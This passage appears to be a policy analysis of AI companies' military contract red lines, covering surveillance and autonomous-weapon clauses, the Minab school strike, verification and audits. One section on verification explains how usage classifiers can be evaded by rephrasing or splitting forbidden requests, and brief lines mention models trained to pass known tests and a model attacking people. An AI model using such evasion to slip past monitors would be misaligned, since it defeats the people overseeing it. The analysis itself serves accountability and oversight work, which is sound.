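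Amodei didn't say who would settle a dispute over either prohibition, or what Anthropic would do about a breach. He also described the contracts without quoting them, so his statement gives Anthropic's understanding of them, which may differ from a judge's reading of the text.

### OpenAI's three red lines and the contract beneath them

OpenAI announced three red lines on February 28 and published part of its contract below them. The red lines are blunter than Anthropic's. The second rules out any use of OpenAI technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems," without limiting the ban to "fully" autonomous ones. But the contract starts by allowing the Department to use the system "for all lawful purposes," and each restriction that follows is narrower than the red line it is meant to enforce.

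| Red line as announced | Contract language of February 28 | What the contract still allows |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Monitoring under some constraint |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control" | Directing them where no rule requires human control |
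| No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" | The system will not take over decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules | Automating any decision that no rule reserves for a person |

The "authorities" in the first row include the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence agencies. For weapons, the contract cites the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and requires rigorous testing before deployment.

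On March 2, OpenAI and the Department added two sentences about surveillance. The first says that, "consistent with applicable laws," the Department will not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals." The second says the Department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring," including with personal data it has bought.

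The amendment is an improvement. It drops "mass" and "unconstrained," so the limit can protect individuals as well as large groups. It names purchased data, which was Amodei's main example. It also puts the Department's interpretation on record, which would help OpenAI in a dispute far more than a blog post about what OpenAI believed.

The new sentences have gaps, though. "U.S. persons" is a term from intelligence law that covers citizens, permanent residents and some organizations. It does not cover foreign students, tourists or people without legal status, although many readers would call tracking them inside the country domestic surveillance. OpenAI reported that the Department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement, but the contract language OpenAI quoted does not include that assurance. The amendment did not change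 the wording on weapons.

### What is public about Google, xAI and other suppliers

Google's contract is classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, and most public knowledge of its terms comes from an anonymous source who spoke to The Information in April. The deal reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose." Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed the "all lawful use" standard through its own source, so that part is fairly reliable.

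The restrictions are less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* describes language against using Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control." Outsiders can't tell whether that phrase applies to both uses or only to the weapons. If it applies to both, the Department could conduct mass surveillance as long as somebody supervised it. Google must reportedly also help adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a further clause that denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making."

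That clause probably defeats the restrictions in practice. An agency can break a contract without breaking the law, so it could disregard the restriction on surveillance and still call its decision lawful. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the restrictions "aspirational language with no legal restrictions," according to Axios. If the reports are accurate, he is right, except possibly about Google's freedom to end the contract, which the reports don't address.

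The only publicly known wording of xAI's terms is "all lawful use." *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (Axios, 2026) reports that xAI accepted this standard, and a Defense official confirmed the agreement to Axios. *Elon Musk's xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems* (Abdullahi, 2026) quotes the same line from Axios, so it is not independent confirmation. No exceptions are publicly known. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar terms.

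### A line that moves with the law

Anthropic's wording forbids two uses whether or not the law allows them. OpenAI's February wording allows every lawful use and then forbids what law or Department policy already forbids, so its limits change when those rules change. If Congress banned agencies from buying location data, OpenAI's contract would become stricter the same day without negotiation, and it could become looser just as quickly if Congress repealed a law restricting surveillance.

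A restriction of this kind still has some legal value. An agency that broke surveillance law would already answer to courts, inspectors general and Congress. The restriction would also put the agency in breach of contract, giving the supplier grounds for complaint that it might otherwise lack, and OpenAI says it could then terminate the contract. There is also a democratic argument for leaving the limits to elected officials.

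That argument is weaker for "Department policy," because the customer writes that policy. The Secretary of War can have Directive 3000.09 rewritten without a vote in Congress. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, ordered Secretary Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, or by September 3. The Department does not appear to have published a new version. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth in a letter what would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Hegseth must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change, but a supplier whose restriction depends on the directive has no say in the change.

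OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today," so that later changes would not loosen the limits. The published language supports this only in part. It gives a date for the directive, January 25, 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the laws' names, and Congress has amended both laws many times since. The sentence about human control of weapons has no date. An unpublished clause may fix the date for the whole contract, in which case OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing it.

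### Whether OpenAI's agreement had more guardrails

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's." It argued that other laboratories had reduced their models' safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI also had a third red line. Besides the contract, it kept full discretion over its safety systems, supplied the model only through the cloud and placed cleared staff alongside the Department's.

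Critics focused on the wording. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* noted that Sam Altman's commitment to "human responsibility for the use of force" was weaker than Anthropic's prohibition and closely followed existing Pentagon policy. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* made a similar criticism of the contract. It also questioned OpenAI's argument that a cloud service can't power a fully autonomous weapon, since a server could send targeting decisions to a drone over a data link. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who works part-time at OpenAI, replied that the company meant its red lines and was "not looking for loopholes," but accepted that "the devil is in the details."

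Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that critics who don't trust the government to read laws and contracts honestly have no reason to think it would have honored Anthropic's restrictions. She is right that no wording can bind a customer determined to ignore it, but wording can force a dishonest customer to conceal what it is doing. Under a flat ban, officials who profiled a million Americans would have to hide or deny it, and a journalist who learned the facts could show a breach. Under a ban on "unconstrained monitoring," the officials could admit the profiling and produce a legal opinion that it was constrained, so the journalist could report only a disagreement among lawyers.

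OpenAI may therefore have had more layers of protection but weaker wording, at least on weapons. Its technical layers may also be harder to keep than its wording. NSPM-11 instructs agencies to ensure that no company has "the capability to prevent use of" an AI system on which their missions depend. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's client alert, reads the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower, since it concerns companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy. Taken literally, the policy is harder on a supplier that can block a request than on one that has only a promise in a contract.

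### An agency buys location data

Suppose an office in the Department buys a year of location records for a million phones from a data broker. The records list advertising IDs instead of names. The office asks a model to work out where each phone's owner sleeps, works and worships, and whom they meet. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to compel a phone company to hand over a customer's location history, but agencies have argued that the ruling doesn't cover data they buy. In a CBS interview quoted by The Decoder, Amodei said of such purchases, "That actually isn't illegal. It was just never useful before the era of AI." The example assumes he is right about the law.

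| Wording | Does it forbid the profiles? | Where the argument would be |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's statement | Yes | How many people make it "mass" |
| OpenAI's contract, February 28 | Probably not | Whether internal rules make the monitoring "constrained" |
| OpenAI's contract, March 2 | Probably | Whether the office did it "intentionally" |
| Google's reported terms | Possibly | Whether the restriction binds the government at all |
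| xAI's reported terms | No | Nowhere, once the purchase is lawful |

The two OpenAI versions, only two days apart, lead to different answers. Under the first, an office that limited access to the profiles and deleted them after five years could say it was not monitoring anyone without constraint. Under the second, it would have to explain why a million profiles built from purchased data are not "deliberate tracking." It might argue that the opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws," limits the ban to illegal surveillance. A judge would probably reject that argument, because judges try to avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless. If the law already allows agencies to buy the data, the reference to purchased data would have almost no effect under that reading.

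The word "intentionally" gives the office a better defense, because it could say it was looking for foreign agents in one city and the profiles of Americans were a by-product. Similarly, under Section 702 of FISA, the government may not intentionally target Americans, but it collects many of their messages when they write to foreigners it does target. OpenAI's wording would be much stronger if it also covered searches of data the office had collected by accident.

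The result also depends on which agency buys the data. OpenAI's published language binds only the Department of War. If an immigration agency used the same model under another contract, its limits would depend on that contract, even though OpenAI announced its red line as covering all its technology. If the Department's assurance holds, the NSA could not use the service under this agreement, but a new agreement might have different terms.

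### A weapon whose operator approves only a class of target

An operator launches a drone to search an area 20 kilometers square for two hours. The operator has approved one class of target, mobile rocket launchers. The drone finds a launcher, identifies it as an approved target and destroys it without anyone approving that strike.

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator," so this drone is autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group could be a particular formation of tanks, but the directive expressly excludes a general class or a particular model. The same drone would be semi-autonomous if the operator had chosen the four launchers parked beside a certain bridge.

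The boundary isn't always so clear, because whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on how the Department intends to use it. The category includes homing missiles whose crews follow procedures meant to keep other objects out of the missile's view when it starts looking for its target. Two identical missiles could therefore belong to different categories if their crews had different instructions. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions as the Department puts more AI into weapons.

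The directive does not ban the drone. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the Department fields it. They check, among other things, that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need." Some autonomous weapons don't need the review, such as supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles to defend a base. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

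Anthropic's prohibition probably covers the drone as described. The Congressional Research Service uses "human out of the loop" for this kind of weapon. But the Department could argue that humans were not "entirely" out of the loop, because a person chose the class, the area and the hours. Its case would be stronger if the operator could watch the drone's video and cancel a strike, an arrangement usually called "human on the loop." Anthropic's wording might then allow the weapon even if the operator had only three seconds to react.

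OpenAI's announced red line forbids using its model to direct the drone, with or without a cancel button, but its contract probably doesn't forbid it. The contract restricts the model only where a rule "requires human control," while the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to the Congressional Research Service, this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control. The drone's operator has arguably made all of those decisions. Once the drone had passed its tests and reviews, only OpenAI's technical safeguards would prevent this use.

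Google's reported phrase, "appropriate human oversight and control," is a little stronger than the directive's, because "control" suggests that somebody can stop the weapon. Since Google has no veto, the Department would presumably decide what was appropriate. xAI's reported terms set no limit on the Department's use of the drone beyond requiring that it be lawful.

### How vague wording gives itself away

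A reader can test an unclear word by trying to name something it rules out. "Mass" should rule out some number of people, but neither Anthropic nor Google has publicly given one. "Intentionally" should rule out some conduct that an official could not explain as a by-product. "Independently," in OpenAI's weapons clause, should rule out a weapon that an operator only switches on, but a lawyer could argue that switching it on makes the weapon's actions dependent on a person.

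"Appropriate" does worst in this test. A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls it "a flexible term" because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. That is a sensible reason to use the word in a Department policy covering everything from missile defense to drones, but not in a supplier's promise to the public. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Department for keeping the term in the 2023 directive without clarifying it. The Department's practice might have clarified it, but DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that officials have disclosed little about how they have used the directive or which weapons have gone through its review.

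When a rule is vague, officials can also describe it as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop." The directive covers a category of weapons for which that isn't true. A reader who knew only the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" could not detect the mistake.

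The Senate Armed Services Committee has shown how to make the phrase more exact. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft defense bill, finished in June, would require autonomous weapons to let an operator supervise them, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and record how they select targets. The rocket-launcher drone would fail these requirements if it flew beyond radio contact with no means of calling it off. The draft also urges the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in several Democratic senators' own bills.

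Developers can state limits exactly too. In a Pentagon contest for software to control drones, OpenAI took part only to translate voice commands into digital instructions. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), its role excluded drone control, weapon integration and target selection. An engineer with access to the software could quickly check each of those exclusions, which no one could do for a phrase like "appropriate human oversight."

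Excerpts are another warning sign, even when they are clear. A definition elsewhere in the contract can give "surveillance" a narrow technical meaning, and a precedence clause can let another document override the restriction. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing more of its contract language than its rivals have, but it chose which passages to release. A developer that can't publish a whole contract could at least publish every definition and clause that affects the red line, and state that nothing it left out changes the meaning.

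### Drafting a line that outsiders could test

An invented clause on surveillance that answers all six questions might read:

> The agency and its contractors will not use the model to build or search profiles of more than 100 people in the United States in any 12 months, counted together, from location, browsing or purchase records. This applies whether or not the law allows such profiles. It does not apply to people named in a court order. If the parties disagree, a retired federal judge with a security clearance will decide within 30 days. After a breach, the developer may end this agreement and say publicly that it has done so.

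The 100-profile limit is arbitrary, and an official could fairly ask why 101 would be unacceptable. A precise limit also tempts people to stay just below it, which is why the clause counts the agency and its contractors together. A vague standard can catch evasions that a number misses, but it works well only when someone independent applies it, as judges do with "reasonable" care. Most of the published AI terms don't name anyone to do that. A developer could combine a firm numerical limit with a broader ban on surveillance of political or religious groups that applies even below that limit.

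For weapons, a single sentence would decide the case of the rocket launchers:

> The model will not select or engage any target that a person has not individually approved, except to intercept incoming missiles, rockets or drones.

The Department might well refuse to sign either clause, but it would know what it was refusing. The weapons clause would rule out some uses that could save soldiers' lives, for instance when jamming cuts the link to the operator. A developer that objects only because today's models are unreliable should therefore add to the clause the test result that would end the ban.

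## Checking that a published line is kept

If the Department of War signed a clause requiring a person to approve every target, the supplier might never learn whether officers followed it. A customer that breaks a use restriction has little reason to report itself. To catch a breach, somebody has to see how officials use the model, know enough about the mission to recognize a forbidden use, and be free to tell someone who can act.

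### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic had almost no way to check that the Department kept to its published line. It is undisputed that the company could not read the Department's prompts or control a deployed model. Those facts helped it show in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that it could not sabotage Claude, but they also mean that it could not enforce its own rule.

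Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts. A run of high scores from one office might reveal forbidden work, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, so someone on the government's side would have to look at them and decide to speak up.

Anthropic therefore depended on what its partners, officials and reporters told it, and even asking carried a risk. Michael held it against the company that an executive had asked about one operation, although the court noted that the record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability, the law or morality. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Other suppliers could easily conclude that it is safer not to ask.

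### What OpenAI says it can verify

OpenAI has more information to check, because it supplies its model only through the cloud and has security-cleared staff working with the Department. It also runs classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests or answers. OpenAI says this arrangement will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed."

| Safeguard | What it could detect or prevent | What it could miss |
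|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only supply | Anyone installing the model on a drone or missile, and sudden jumps in use | What officials do with an answer once they have copied it elsewhere |
| Classifiers | Openly forbidden requests, such as one to track every member of a protest group | Forbidden work split into ordinary-looking requests |
| Cleared OpenAI staff | Suspicious patterns over weeks, and projects that officials discuss with them | Projects that officials keep from them |
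| Right to end the contract | Nothing, though it may deter a breach | Any breach that the other safeguards miss |

Classifiers should work best against large or careless misuse. Suppose a classifier has an independent one-in-five chance of catching each forbidden request. If an office makes 30 such requests, the classifier has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one. But if the office finds a harmless-looking phrasing and uses it all 30 times, the classifier may miss every request.

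The purpose of a request is harder to detect. An analyst who asks the model to match two lists of phone numbers may be tracing a foreign spy ring or the members of a mosque in Ohio, and the two requests could be identical. OpenAI's surveillance limit protects "U.S. persons," but a phone number doesn't reveal its owner's immigration status. A classifier also can't determine whether a judge has approved the search unless the user truthfully says so.

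OpenAI's checks would be independent of the Department, but OpenAI would have a reason not to find a breach, since it could lose a contract and some of its reputation. Staff who found a breach on a classified network would also have to keep the details secret. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract after a violation, but the public might learn only that the contract had ended, not why.

Outsiders have been able to confirm very little of this. They can read the parts of the contract that OpenAI published, and they know the Department lists the company as a supplier. There appears to be no public test of the classifiers, no count of the requests they have flagged, and no account of who reads the logs. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in the internal message that leaked in March, but he runs a competitor and presumably had no access to the system.

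OpenAI could provide better evidence without revealing secrets. An outside tester could write 1,000 forbidden requests, mix them with ordinary ones on an unclassified copy of the service, and publish the share of forbidden requests that the classifiers caught. The result would show whether OpenAI was likely to notice if the Department crossed the red lines, though it would not prove that the Department had respected them.

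### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. The attack killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Other counts range from just over 150 to 175 dead. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not released its findings by November 26, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from reporters and unnamed officials.

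*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System in the wider campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Claude was one component of Maven, according to Defense One (2026).

Reports differ on what Claude did there. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) states that Maven used Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them and match them with weapons. A source close to Anthropic said in Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude was used extensively in Iran but did not draw up target lists.

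Less is certain about the school itself. *The New York Times* reported in March on a preliminary finding that officers at US Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Futurism, officials called this human error regardless of what role AI had played. A later *Los Angeles Times* report, relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, described two central failures: officers had missed a note from an analyst who noticed changes at the site years earlier, and the military's computer systems did not share information with each other.

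In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the unreleased review listed overreliance on AI among several preventable failures, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Overreliance on Palantir AI System Contributed to US Strike* (2026) adds rushed target reviews and weakened civilian protections. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). These articles seem to depend on the same Bloomberg investigation, so they don't confirm one another.

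Even if Maven did recommend the school, it may not have malfunctioned, because software working as intended can list a school as a military site if it draws on an old record. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people, not AI. Bad data and human error could both be to blame, since a hurried officer may trust a recommendation based on an outdated record.

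On this evidence, Maven probably helped to put the school on the target list. Whether Claude contributed is unknown, at least to the public.

In a Bloomberg interview in June, Amodei said, "we don't know exactly how these models were used." He still maintained that the strike had not violated Anthropic's policies, because he thought the principle that a human makes the final decision "was obeyed here." The Next Web objected that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model.

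The objection is mostly right. Amodei may have been reasoning from normal procedure, in which Maven recommends a target and an officer approves it. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he too believed a human had made the final decision. They are probably correct. But normal procedure is weak evidence about one strike on the first day of a war, especially since investigators reportedly found that the reviews were rushed.

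### What a supplier can honestly promise about use

Full access to the records might not have revealed a breach in Minab either. Anthropic's rule forbids weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. If Claude had proposed the school as a target and an officer had approved the strike after ten seconds, that approval would have satisfied the rule. Many people who heard about the rule probably assumed it was stricter.

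The value of an approval depends partly on how much time the reviewer had. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. If 50 people shared the work, each target could get 72 minutes. Planners may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war. The Department has not published figures that would show which of these is closest to the truth. In June, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, asked, "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" He warned that adding Claude to the system could dilute human judgment.

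A supplier that cannot see its customer's work can truthfully say that its contract forbids a use and that it cannot tell whether the customer complies, but it has no basis for saying that nobody uses its model that way. After an incident like Minab, Amodei's admission that he didn't know was accurate and useful. He should have stopped there, or said that he was assuming the officers had followed normal procedure.

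A supplier could also seek a contract requiring the Department to tell the supplier's cleared staff, within 90 days, whether the model had contributed to a strike that killed civilians. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards." This requirement would give the supplier no say in any operation, so the usual objection to supplier vetoes would not apply. The Department might still refuse, because a written answer could leak or help the victims' lawyers, but the military needs the same information to improve its tools.

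### Who else could check

Other people can see some of what a supplier can't. None of them combines good access with independence and a habit of publishing.

| Who checks | Access | Independence | Whether findings become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government evaluators | Models before release, if the developer agrees | They work for a government that also buys the models | Often not |
| Congress | Classified records, if officials hand them over | Separate from the executive, but partisan | Sometimes, after long delays |
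| The Department's inspector general | Most of the Department's records | The president can dismiss the inspector general | Often, as an unclassified report |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The developer's own controls | The developer chooses them | No known duty to publish |
| Employees | Whatever they see at work | They risk their jobs, and may have motives of their own | Only if they speak, and often without a name |

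The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, focusing on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when the government announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) called this a policy shift. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, a description that doesn't fit an independent inspector.

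An executive order of June 2 called for a further voluntary review of the most capable models, which developers would submit up to 30 days before release. The White House then decided to keep the review framework secret, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the evaluators' identities or the reasons for a result. Some secrecy is sensible, because a developer could train its model to pass a test whose questions it had seen, but that doesn't justify hiding who does the testing or what counts as passing. Regulators of medicines and cars publish their criteria and keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine, as Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out.

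Even an open review would not help much with a use restriction, because the review takes place before any customer has used the model, and no test can show what an agency will ask the model to do a year later. Evaluators can check a technical limit or a capability threshold, since anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. Britain's AI Security Institute did this when it published its findings about Mythos 5's attack on real people.

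**Congress and the inspector general.** Minab shows how slowly congressional oversight can work. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released the investigation, according to Amnesty International USA. In July lawmakers again demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A few days later, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported, citing CNN, that the military had also put off an intelligence review of the attack. Congress has strong powers over budgets, but in this case it still had no answer after nine months. The Congress that takes office in January, after Republican losses in the November elections, may press harder.

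The Department's inspector general has better routine access and can examine contracts as well as operations. But the law lets the Secretary stop an inquiry that involves operational plans or intelligence, as long as Congress is told. President Trump also dismissed the previous inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. Even so, in December 2025 the office published an unclassified report criticizing Secretary Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to share details of a military strike.

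Inspectors and committees mostly check whether officials obeyed the law. That works for OpenAI's contract, which ties its limits to the law, but officials could break Anthropic's stricter limits and still pass an ordinary legal review. To detect this, an inspector would have to compare the officials' conduct with Anthropic's contract.

**The accord's auditors.** On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Under the accord, each company should have controls on its most capable models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).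 The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by January 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Michael, an official who objected to one company's limits, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on these dates with the companies. He has no known power over an audit, but his role puts him in a position to influence how all six companies report on their safeguards.

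Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who may serve as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her company sells such audits and would gain from stricter standards, but her examples are convincing. An audit firm might assess controls it helped design, or agree to a scope so narrow that readers mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement.

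Scope is the main problem for military red lines. The accord concerns a developer's controls on its models, including those against cyber, biological and chemical risks, so an auditor could check whether Anthropic follows its own biological threshold. On a classified network, Anthropic's only technical controls are the model's training and a monitor that records risk scores but cannot block anything. Anthropic could not show an auditor those scores. OpenAI says it runs stronger controls, but an auditor would need a security clearance and the Department's permission to examine them in use.

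**Employees and leaks.** A developer's staff can reveal that their company has weakened a safeguard, but they usually can't see what a military customer does. People inside the government know more about that. After the Minab strike, a programmer who works on logistics for the Department told a local news site that the Department had integrated "a Claude-based system" with "many core operational decisions." According to Defense One, this gave the wrong impression of Claude's role, since Claude was only one part of Maven. The programmer revealed something true and important, but could probably see only a small part of the system.

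The officials who spoke to Bloomberg had read or worked on the investigation, so their accounts are more valuable. They also told reporters about findings the Department had not released, which can end a career. Reporters protect such people by withholding their names, but readers then can't judge their motives. Legal protections for whistleblowers mostly cover reports to officials, which may never become public.

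Outsiders can establish much without a leak. The Associated Press reconstructed the attack from video, human rights reports and interviews, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Investigators can identify a missile from its fragments, but only the Department's records, and perhaps Palantir's, could show which program suggested the building.

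Officials have some choice about whether to disclose a model's role in a war, and they sometimes disclose it when it suits them. In March, Central Command declined to comment when reporters asked about the school strike and whether AI had a role in it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By June, the administration was defending Elon Musk's data center in a lawsuit, and it disclosed that the military had used his company's model, Grok, to support strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*).

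### Grading a claimed line

A reader can grade a developer's line by asking five questions.

1. Is the line clear enough for two people to agree on what would break it?
2. Does anyone keep records that would reveal a breach?
3. Does someone independent of both the developer and the customer examine those records?
4. Will that person publish the result, at least in summary?
5. Has a published result found that the customer or developer kept to the line?

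A line is *verified* if all five answers are yes, though only for the period the check covered. It is *verifiable* if the first four are yes. If any of those four is no or unknown, the reader is taking the line on trust.

**Compliance with Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare has been taken on trust.** The court confirmed that the Department's usage policy always contained the ban, but not that the Department obeyed it. The definition is fairly clear at the extremes, and the Department presumably keeps records of its strikes, but no independent person is known to have compared those records with the ban. Anthropic also took the Department's compliance on trust while the Department was using Claude.

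**OpenAI's ban on domestic surveillance is taken on trust, but is easier to improve.** The word "intentionally" leaves room for argument about what would break the ban. OpenAI's classifiers may produce useful records, which the company says it can check, but it has a stake in the result and has not said that anyone independent will check them. The auditor it has agreed to hire could do so. To make the ban verifiable, OpenAI would have to tighten the wording, get the auditor security clearance, include the classified service in the audit and commit to publishing a summary.

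## Changing or withdrawing a published line

Even if every customer obeys a line, the developer can still rewrite or remove it. Developers have good reasons to revise their lines, because models improve and new dangers appear. OpenAI and Anthropic each call their safety framework a "living document." But few readers notice when a sentence is removed from a web page, and an official who wants a restriction gone may prefer a quiet change.

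### What an open change requires

To change a published line openly, a developer has to announce what will replace it and why before the change takes effect, so that people who relied on the old line have time to respond. Thirty days' notice would give employees time to object and customers time to look elsewhere. A stricter rule against an urgent danger can take effect immediately.

The developer should also publish the old and new text side by side, or a copy with the changes marked. Otherwise, a reader of the new page can't see what was removed.

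The stated reason should be specific enough to check, such as "a rival has released a similar model without this safeguard." A reason like "we rewrote the page for clarity" is too vague because it could accompany any edit. If a customer asked for the change, the developer should say so, or say that it can't discuss the matter. It should also name the person or board that approved the change, who can then answer for it.

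Finally, the developer should explain whether the new text applies to contracts customers have already signed and to older models still running on classified networks.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for updating the policy as a usual part of these documents. In April 2025 OpenAI made a fairly good promise about such updates. It said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, but it would first confirm that the risk had changed and "publicly acknowledge that we are making an adjustment," according to a news report copied at steamdeveloper.pages.dev (2025). California's law requires less. Its 30-day rule for safety frameworks lets a company explain a change after making it, and the rule doesn't cover usage policies.

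Four well-known revisions compare as follows.

| | OpenAI's military ban, 2024 | Google's pledges, 2025 | Anthropic's safety framework, 2026 | OpenAI's safety framework, from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | None known | None known | None known | Yes |
| Old and new text | Journalists compared them | Journalists compared them | Old version still online, but no marked-up copy listed | No new text yet |
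| Reason | Vague, then specific | General | Detailed | Detailed |
| Who approved it | Not named | Not named, though two executives explained it | Chief executive and board | Not yet applicable |
| Systems in use | Not explained | Not explained | Existing safeguards stay | Stricter controls already apply |

### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI then deleted "military and warfare," and The Intercept (2024) revealed the deletion two days later. OpenAI had written in its changelog that it updated the policy "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance," according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, but readers could not have learned from that entry that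 OpenAI had removed a ban.

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. The Decoder reported that he would not say whether the remaining rule against harming others banned military use in general. The policy still prohibited using OpenAI's services to develop or use weapons.

OpenAI later gave a more useful reason in a statement quoted by Army Technology. A spokesperson said that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open source software, and that it was unclear whether the old policy allowed such work. By OpenAI's account, government work played a part in the deletion, but there is no public evidence that an official asked for it.

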